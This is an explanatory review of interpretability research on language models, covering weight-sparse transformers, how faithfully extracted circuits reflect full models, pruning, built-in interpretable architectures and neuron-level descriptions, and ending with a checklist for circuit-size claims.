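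For the string circuit, a reader who followed every connection would examine 41 to find the nine that matter for this task. That is manageable, and some of the other 32 might show what else the same units do. For the bracket circuit, the reader would have to examine 1,500 connections and, without a specific task in mind, would not know which ones to ignore.

Another circuit tracks a variable's type. When the code sets a variable called "current" to a set or to text, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token marked with that name and copies its type to the point where the model uses it. The researchers inferred these two steps from the circuit, but they describe it as only partly interpretable.

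These full edge counts are a better guide to how hard a network is to read than the size of the isolated circuits, because they show how heavily a circuit's units are connected to the rest of the network. A small circuit shows only that one task needs few units.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Most language models are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, using what they call a bridge at each layer. Each bridge has one function that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that does the reverse.

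Training penalized errors in translating the activations and differences in output when computation switched partway through between the dense and sparse models, in either direction. If training succeeds, a researcher can find a meaningful unit in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model.

They tried this with two units. The first, in a four-layer sparse model, represented whether a quotation mark was single or double. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, then changed the sparse unit to the value it would have for a single mark. After they translated this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The second unit represented whether a line of code should end in a colon, and changing it had a smaller effect in the expected direction.

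This is early evidence that a sparse model can help researchers control a dense one, but the researchers chose both units by hand, and both came from simple tasks. A successful change also doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way, because the change works as long as the bridge maps it to a direction in the dense model that affects the choice of quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues hope that dense and sparse models share circuit patterns, which would let people learn the patterns from sparse models and then look for them in larger dense ones. They found that the same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds of model to predict. This is weak evidence for shared circuits, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

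Comparing the circuits directly is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, with 0 to 90 percent of their weights set to zero. They compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero. The circuits seemed to share most of their ten top-ranked attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance. A claim that two models share a circuit therefore means little unless researchers say which parts they compared and how.

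### What limits the method

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern chips get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered at random. Training also computes updates for all the weights, including those that end up at zero. Gao and colleagues think engineering could reduce the computation needed, but that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

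They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an unsolved problem. The models are also narrow, since they were trained only on Python code, more than a quarter of which was deliberately simple and repetitive.

Even in these models, many units mix concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Others convey information through the strength of their activation, so a description has to explain what different strengths mean, as well as when the units are active. In the bracket circuit, for example, one unit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

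To measure how well a circuit's units can be described as simply on or off, the researchers allowed each unit only two values and checked how much worse the circuit performed. This restriction usually reduced performance less when the model had more nonzero weights, although such models have larger circuits. Making a model sparser can therefore shrink its circuits while making their units harder to describe as on or off.

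The evidence that people understand the circuit diagrams is thin and consists of three case studies. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. They already knew the models, the tasks and the hypothesis. They didn't ask anyone else to predict the models' behavior from the diagrams, or spend a day on a dense model's circuit for comparison. The 16-fold difference measures only the size of the diagrams. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

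### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers thought to test. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally processes.

Their method works on one nonzero weight at a time:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
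2. Collect the tokens that account for 90 percent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Show these to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
4. Score every function and keep the best.

The score depends on four measurements of the model's loss. CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, and CE_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule f applies, and CE_¬f is the loss when it is present only where the rule doesn't apply. From these, the researchers compute

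recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, which means the rule covers nearly all the places where the weight matters.

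A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens is needed because a rule that is always true would get perfect recovery without explaining anything. A rule that picks half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5 and fail.

With 100 guesses per weight, some rules will fit the original text by luck, so the researchers tested each winning rule on new text. In the strictest version, they scored the rule on ten separate samples and counted the weight as interpretable only if the rule's average score passed and was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

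| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Gao and colleagues built the first model, and Drori trained the two short-story models. Those two give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. On the original text, the sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's, but in the strictest test it is more than six times as high. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported only rates that correspond to the test on one new sample, which were 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. Quoting those figures would overstate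 how many weights have a dependable description and understate the relative advantage of sparse models.

One reason for the gap is that a single weight in a dense model usually has very little effect, and when removing a weight barely changes the loss, its score is mostly noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remains among weights with large effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had few weights with effects that large, and the rules for those few worked poorly on new text.

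The percentages also don't show how many nonzero weights each model has. About 98 percent of the weights in the sparse story model are zero. For every million possible connections, it would have about 20,000 nonzero weights, of which about 1,900 pass the strictest test and 18,000 do not. The dense model would have about 15,000 that pass and 985,000 that do not. Sparse training helps mainly by leaving far fewer weights unexplained, but readers would still have no reliable rule for about nine in ten of the sparse model's connections.

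The rules can add detail to a description of a unit. One neuron in the Python model seems simply to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine incoming weights separate numbers with one, two and three digits. However, the rules describe only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. They also can't easily express meaning or anything that depends on distant text. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back. So some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that these rules can't describe.

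The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching between four changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better. As with automated interpretability scores, no people took part. A weight that passes has a short rule that a computer can check, but the study did not test whether reading thousands of these rules helps people predict what the model will do.

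## Checking that a small circuit is what the model computes

A circuit search looks for the fewest units that can do a task, but it does not check that they do it the way the full model does. A circuit can therefore be small, readable and accurate on the task, yet misrepresent how the model works. This limitation applies to the 16-fold difference in circuit size that Gao and colleagues reported, since their evidence came from such a search.

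Drori repeated that work with models trained on short stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then compared the circuits with the full models they came from.

### Circuits that reach the right answer in the wrong way

One of Drori's tasks was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". To test whether the search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that chose the assigned word more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 units for the real task. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 units is still a small circuit for a behavior that the full model doesn't have.

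Circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit did not show this, because it contained none of the units that direct the head's attention. In the circuit, the head spread its attention evenly over the whole phrase. The circuit still worked because its value units were active almost only on names, so an average over all the tokens picked out the name.

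Some units' activations meant something different in the isolated circuit than in the full model. In one isolated circuit, a unit was negative for questions and close to zero for other sentences, which made it look like a question detector. In the full model, the same unit's activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Labeling units by their activity in the isolated circuit can therefore be misleading. Gao and colleagues avoided this mistake for one unit in their string-closing circuit by checking its activity on ordinary code in the full model.

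The last test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the gender of the first person named. Drori ran the search only on sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can get these right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have relied mainly on the first person's gender.

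Drori ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting point, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Some of the resulting circuits had the right rule, but many had the wrong one and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. This is the most serious of the four problems, because people want a circuit that helps them predict what the model will do on new inputs. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues did better, since it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model made.

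Drori's circuits may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, who replaced removed units with their average activations. Drori replaced them with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more units for the pronoun task.

Drori concluded that the search method is flawed, and did not take the results as evidence against training with sparse weights. A better search might still find smaller circuits in sparse models, but someone would have to rerun the comparison to find out.

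Other sparse tools can create a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines networks trained to imitate a model's layers using a few active features. In a toy model whose logic the researchers knew, sparsity penalties could favor replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid the chain.

### How normalization lets a few units replace many

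Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which transformers use to keep activations at a steady size. It subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number, then divides the results by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size.

Suppose the list just before the final prediction is 4, −4, 28, −28, where a larger first number favors "she" and four units each added 1 to that number. The average is 0 and the root mean square is 20, so normalization turns the first number into 4/20, or 0.2. A circuit keeps one of the four units and removes most of the other activity, leaving 1, −1, 1, −1. The root mean square is now 1, so the first number stays at 1. The one unit in the circuit therefore favors "she" five times as strongly as all four did together in the full model.

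Researchers can prevent this by dividing by 20, the full model's value, even when they run the circuit alone. The first number is then 0.05, a quarter of its value in the full model, which is the unit's real share.

Drori confirmed that the activations entering the last normalization were smaller in the pruned models. Fixing the divisors at the full model's values meant that circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. It also made circuits generalize better to sentences with two names of the same gender in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so rescaling can't be the only cause of false circuits.

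### Removing the other units in different combinations

A standard search removes everything outside the circuit at once, which tests only one combination of removals. Suppose one unit outside the circuit adds 3 to the score for "she" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both appear irrelevant, even though removing either one alone would change the score by 3. A large network has many units that could cancel out this way.

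Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They kept the circuit intact and weakened everything else by varying amounts, from not at all to complete removal. They either chose the amounts at random or used an optimizer to find amounts that made the output as wrong as possible. They call the second method adversarial ablation. If the parts outside the circuit don't matter, the model's answer should stay the same under both methods.

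They tried this on a dense language model with 67 million parameters, after splitting its weights into about 10,000 simple pieces. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for two circuits found in different ways.

| How the search tested circuits | Pieces in the circuit | Everything else removed | Everything else weakened at random | Everything else weakened adversarially |
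|---|---|---|---|---|
| By removing everything else at once | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| By weakening everything else, both randomly and adversarially | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to explain. Some pieces pass along to the next word the information that a princess is female, and others respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The circuit also gives the right answer for "The lady lost". But it leaves out the pieces that make other predictions less likely, so it explains why "her" is a possible answer but not why the model ranks it above other words. With everything else removed, both circuits also gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. This is a warning sign because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer.

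A search that used only random ablation found a circuit of 14 pieces, but the circuit's probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test. Random choices seldom produce the combinations of ablations that do the most damage.

Testing a circuit with the rest of the model removed can also hide how much its pieces matter. In a task where the model had to close an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pieces that write the second attention layer's output at the last position. This lowered the full model's probability for the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, but the probability stayed near 1 when they removed the same pieces from the circuit alone.

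Adversarial ablation can break even a reasonable circuit if the optimizer searches long enough, because it can combine small, random effects from parts that hardly matter. The decomposition of the whole model withstood about 20 optimization steps fairly well but failed badly at 160. The researchers have no fully satisfying answer for how much resistance to require, so a claim that a circuit passed should include the number of steps.

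Redundancy is harder to detect. If two mechanisms do the same job, a circuit that contains one of them will give the right answer no matter what happens to the other. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), this kind of decomposition missed many of the attention pieces in a toy model trained to have redundant attention layers.

### Pruned vision transformers under stricter controls

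Zhang took several of these precautions when comparing dense and pruned vision transformers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. For each of 100 classes of photographs, the paper's evaluation, IMPACT, searches for a circuit that can predict whether the model will choose that class.

Zhang also finetuned a dense model in the same way as the pruned ones, and this control changed the interpretation of some results. For example, finetuning lowered a score for how well a model's most influential late-layer units distinguish a class from other images, and pruning partly reversed the loss. The score was 0.853 for the original model, 0.773 for the finetuned dense model, and 0.791 for the model pruned by 70 percent. Without the control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would have suggested that pruning made units less specific.

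Zhang also searched for circuits that reproduced the model's decisions, including its mistakes, because a search that uses the correct labels can find rules the model doesn't follow. To demonstrate this, Zhang used such a search to find circuits that assigned images of one class to an unrelated class. The circuits did so with 93 percent accuracy on new images, much like Drori's circuits for the nonsense task.

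Zhang used a normalization clamp to prevent rescaling. Each normalization step divides by the full model's value or the circuit's, whichever is larger, so it can't amplify the remaining units. When Zhang fixed the divisors exactly, as Drori did, some calculations overflowed and nine circuits were left with no units.

A circuit can be smaller if it matches its model less closely, so Zhang compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. Zhang measured the match with Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. If a heavily pruned model identifies an alligator in only 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never identifies one agrees with the model 90 percent of the time but has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest kappa and trimmed the other models' circuits until their kappa fell to that level.

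The modularity gap in the table is how far a network's normalized cut falls below that of shuffled copies, so a larger gap means clearer groups in the weights.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, as a share of all units | Circuit weights, as a share of all remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
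| 90% of weights removed | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger. Finetuning alone enlarged the dense model's circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70 percent added another 0.58. None of the alternative settings Zhang tested with the clamp in place clearly reduced circuit size.

I would not put much weight on the increase in circuit size itself. *Sparse but Not Simpler* also reports that pruned models are fragile, and a circuit in a fragile model may need extra units just to pass the test. When Zhang replaced a random 10 percent of units with their averages, the dense model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, compared with 50 percent for the finetuned model with 70 percent of its weights removed and 2 percent for the one with 90 percent removed. In a smaller check on 20 classes, Zhang replaced removed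 units with their activations on other images, and one of the models with 90 percent of its weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits.

The circuits did contain information that mattered for their classes. Zhang removed 70 percent of the dense model's weights without finetuning, then restored some of them for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside the class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage to the model's predictions for that class, measured by log-probability. Restoring the same number from other classes' circuits or from random sets of units undid at most 42 percent. But a circuit with 15 percent of the model's 74,160 units has about 11,000 units, far too many for a person to read.

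### Why counting weights and counting units disagree

The circuits in the pruned models look far simpler when measured by their number of weights. They have about a third as many after 70 percent pruning and a ninth as many after 90 percent. Pruning would produce almost the same reductions if it left every circuit's units unchanged, because removing 70 or 90 percent of a circuit's weights leaves three tenths or one tenth of them.

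The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing a circuit's weights by all the weights that remain in the model. This share rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if pruning had concentrated each decision in a smaller part of the network. Evidence that a *decision* has become simpler therefore has to come from a count of units or a share of the remaining weights.

The results for pruning don't carry over directly to models trained with sparse weights. Zhang's pruning methods rank each weight by its size, or by its size multiplied by the activity of its input. They ignore which classes the weight is used for, so they don't encourage separate units for separate classes. In sparse training, however, the units develop under a limit on connections.

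However, training from scratch may not be the only way to get smaller circuits. Yan and colleagues replaced a dense model's table of weights, W, with the product of two sparse tables, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. At nearly equal loss, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections to pass the same tests than circuits from competing methods did. The results may differ from those of pruning because this method creates new units instead of keeping the original ones.

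Pruning can also change what the surviving units do, so finding the same units in a pruned model doesn't show that they still do the same job. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned GPT-2 and examined a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads that chooses between two names. Removing 30 percent of the neurons outside the attention layers, starting with those that had the smallest weights, left all 26 heads in place. But the heads that normally favor the right name now favored the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7 percent. The model's perplexity, a general measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still lower than that of a model that had lost attention heads at random (74.6 compared with 140.1).

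### How the choice of circuit changes the conclusion

Even without pruning, one model can yield different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found substantially different circuits by changing only the order in which a standard search visited the attention heads in each layer. Zhang found that the order of the training images also affected the circuits. When the search processed the images one class at a time, circuits in one model pruned to 90 percent were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.5 points.

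Sheng and Fu, in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that a circuit's reported size can also depend on the kind of circuit extracted. They compared proof-writing models whose early training covered proofs with one rule, proofs with several rules, or both. Models trained on both had the smallest compact circuits, but models trained only on proofs with several rules had the smallest circuits when the researchers included more kinds of units and required each circuit to stay within a fixed loss. Raising the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08 also changed which models had the largest circuits.

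The size rankings otherwise stayed the same, both when Sheng and Fu repeated the compact extraction and when they changed how the larger circuits represented attention. So a size comparison can be reproducible and still hold for only one definition of a circuit.

Claims that two models share a circuit need even more care. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a sparse one. The overlap between the models' top-ranked attention heads was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the program broke ties by listing heads in a fixed order, but 0.03 when it broke them at random. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

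### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

If a circuit matters for a task, removing it from the full model should damage performance on that task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is an example of good practice. It tested 75 circuits, and each performed better than 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six.

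A circuit can pass this test because every task depends on it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five dense language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for another.

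Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. With one search method, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of any one example's circuit. For heads and blocks, the figure was 89 percent. A diagram of neurons may therefore describe only one example, and a diagram of heads and blocks may show parts the model uses for everything.

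### A checklist for claims based on circuit size

The first three checks require only a careful reading of the study. The others require access to the model.

1. Find out what the researchers counted. If they counted weights or connections, look for the number of units and the circuit's share of all remaining weights.
2. Check that the dense model has the same loss and received the same finetuning as the sparse one.
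3. Check that the circuits match their own models equally well, after correcting for chance. Be suspicious of a circuit that does the task better than its model.
4. Prevent normalization from amplifying the remaining units, and see whether the size difference survives.
5. Run the same search on a nonsense task, and repeat the real search with different random seeds.
6. Weaken the units outside the circuit at random and adversarially, and report how many steps the optimizer took.
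7. Remove the circuit from the full model, and compare the damage with that from a random set of the same size and from another task's circuit.
8. Use the circuit to predict the full model's answers on inputs unlike those in the search, especially inputs on which two plausible rules disagree.

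## Choosing between building structure in and explaining a dense model afterwards

Someone who wants an understandable language model can build structure into it before training, or train an ordinary dense model and explain it afterwards. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers take the first approach, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs, and counts structure as built in only if the model computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model doesn't qualify, because it only approximates activations that the model computes without it.

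### Experts chosen by a router

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights gᵢ that add up to 1. With Eᵢ(x) as the output of expert i, the layer computes

output = sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts

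Suppose a router scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 and runs only the two with the highest scores. The softmax function turns those two scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x).

A reader can therefore see which experts handled a token, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* treats this traceable path as a source of transparency. This claim rests on the design rather than on evidence about readers. The path explains little unless each expert has a function that a person can name, and ordinary training does little to produce such functions. The router learns whatever assignment lowers the loss, and developers often add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts regardless of what the tokens mean.

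A layer also usually has far fewer experts than concepts to handle. If 64 experts had to handle 33,000 concepts, each would cover about 500 on average, even with no overlap. The units inside each expert are still densely connected. As in Béna and Goodman's experiments, a network's modules can be separate without doing different jobs.

Designers can make experts easier to describe by making them smaller and more numerous, so that each has a narrower function. People then have many more experts to examine. In the extreme case, every expert is a single unit, and the layer closely resembles the one in Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, which needed eight times as many units per layer as a dense model of equal loss.

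### Separating attention from the other layers

In an ordinary transformer, attention layers and feed-forward layers (which contain the neurons) add their results to the same residual stream, so someone inspecting the stream can't tell which kind of layer wrote what. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits this stream in two. Only attention layers write to the "token stream", which starts with the input tokens, and only feed-forward layers write to the "context stream", which starts empty. Feed-forward layers read the sum of the two streams. Attention layers use the sum to calculate how much weight to give each position, but copy content only from the token stream.

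They also limited how attention heads exchange information. Their model has six heads with 86 numbers each, so mixing all of these numbers ordinarily takes a table of 516 × 516, or 266,256, weights. The version they recommend, called Kronecker mixing, uses one weight for each pair of heads. A person can read the resulting 36 weights as a table showing how much each head passes to each other head. In the strictest version, heads exchange nothing at this step.

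Kronecker mixing in the attention layers raised the loss by 2.5 percent, from 2.42 to 2.48. Keeping the heads separate in both kinds of layer raised it by about 8 percent, to 2.62. These figures leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense model in this comparison already had two streams. In another experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss by 3.5 percent, from 2.58 to 2.67. If the increases multiply, the recommended design has about 6 percent higher loss than an ordinary transformer, and the strictest one about 12 percent. These estimates are rough because the second experiment used a larger vocabulary and less training.

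The small differences may not be reliable either. Two experiments appear to use the same six-head Kronecker design, but its loss is 2.48 in one and 2.84 in the other. That gap is six times as large as the one between Kronecker and dense mixing. The abstract also gives the model's size as 29 million parameters, while the description of the experiments gives about 23 million.

Kerce and Fox's evidence that the design is interpretable comes from measurements of the network, without human participants. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36 percent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 percent. The model therefore depends on both streams, but readers can't tell from this what either contains. Increasing the number of heads from 4 to 16 doubled a measure of how differently they distribute their attention, from 0.42 to 0.85, but heads can differ without being easy to describe.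 The design also leaves some parts dense, including the weights that determine where each head attends and, in the recommended version, the feed-forward layers.

### Adding a layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a larger model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible word, they inserted a module whose parts correspond to named concepts. The score for a word y is a sum:

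score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y)

Each φ is one concept's contribution, and ρ is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 6, with 3.5 from "soccer", 1.5 from "sports results" and a remainder of 1. Removing "soccer" at this step lowers the score to exactly 2.5. A user can calculate this without rerunning the model because the last step only adds. The model is therefore separable at this step, much like an additive model.

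The team needed a list of concepts to train this module. A language model wrote almost 14 million different tags for samples of text, and a clustering algorithm grouped them into 80,000 clusters. After removing incoherent clusters and merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 33,732 concepts. They then trained another model to label the rest of the training text. Its labels were less accurate, with an average relevance of 2.94 on a 1-to-5 scale, as judged by a language model, compared with 3.50 for the concepts assigned through the original tags.

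Madsen and colleagues did test people, but only on the names of the concepts. For each concept, they found the words that are unusually common in text with that label:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that makes up 1 in 1,000 words in text about a concept, but 1 in 100,000 overall, has a lift of 100. Nine people looked at such word lists for 100 concepts, named the concepts and rated the lists' coherence. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of responses and were incoherent in 17 percent. Eight people then rated different names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names did at least as well as names other people had written, and far better than names taken from related concepts.

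This is good evidence that the names suit the text, although it covers few concepts. But the participants never saw the model use a concept, and they did not have to predict or correct its output. A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum would still correctly give the effect of removing that concept, but the name would mislead the reader about what had been removed.

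The module takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. The team trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computation and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B also scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models on benchmarks. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the difference reflects both the module and less training. Of the built-in designs here, this one has the best evidence that it can work in a large model with only a modest loss of performance. However, the transformer that determines which concepts are active is still an ordinary dense network.

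### Reading the neurons of a dense model

Much of the case for built-in structure depends on the belief that the neurons of a dense model are too entangled to use. Arora and colleagues challenged this with their circuits for matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the size of this preference. They measured

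faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_circuit is the preference when only the circuit's neurons behave normally, m_full is that of the intact model, and m_none is the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's own neurons fixed and all others left intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and the preference without any neurons is 0, then faithfulness is 0.95.

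Their circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. It needs about as few units as a circuit made from sparse autoencoder features, and it requires no extra training. Their method ranks neurons by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentence by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects m. It makes that estimate by holding the model's nonlinear steps at their current values, so that the model behaves like a linear one around that sentence.

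In a second case, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

These results are a serious problem for the assumption that dense models have no small circuits, but they don't show that the neurons are easy for people to understand. The agreement sentences came from four simple templates. A circuit made only of neurons leaves out how attention carries information from the subject to the verb. The faithfulness test holds everything outside the circuit fixed at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues showed that this can let a misleading circuit pass.

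In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire went further by describing what neurons do. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but examined individual neurons rather than whole experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This partly answers the objection that descriptions cover only a unit's strongest activations, since those seem to matter most. But a 2.9 percent increase is not negligible, and it is larger than the 2.5 percent penalty that Kerce and Fox report for their recommended design.

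AI agents wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the language model predicted a neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the neuron with these predictions undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it, though only where the neuron was strongly active. No people had to use the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

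Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Designers made those improvements to help networks learn, so in this case making the neurons readable took no extra design work.

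If this holds in general, the choice between building structure in and explaining the model afterwards matters much less. But the best evidence from people suggests otherwise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's participants found none of the newer classifiers easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The study tested units from across each network, so the last layer could still have improved. To find out, someone would have to run the same forced-choice test on that layer in both versions.

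### Making the weights sparse after training

Yan and colleagues call their way of splitting a dense model's table of weights, W, into two sparse tables, A and B, sparse weight decomposition. It looks for the tables that minimize the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a list of activations that the model actually produces, and the total number of nonzero entries in A and B can't exceed a fixed limit. Using real activations matters because two sparse tables can't match W for every possible input. The method accepts larger errors on inputs that the model rarely encounters.

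Both tables have to be sparse for each unit to have few connections. One table in GPT-2 Small connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard exact factorization, also splits this table into units, but each unit generally connects to every input and output, so it has 3,840 connections. A unit that reads from five inputs and writes to four outputs has nine. Yan and colleagues tested exact dense factorizations as a control and found that factorizing alone did not produce the small circuits.

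They compared the method with two others that also rewrite parts of a trained model, on tasks such as choosing between two names. They compared circuits only when the rewritten models' losses differed by at most 0.001. Their circuits were usually smaller, in models from GPT-2 Small to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. Fitting the tables took less than 1 percent of the data that the other methods used, and one version of the method needs no data. One of the other two methods was a modified form of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, because the original did not reproduce the model closely enough to compare.

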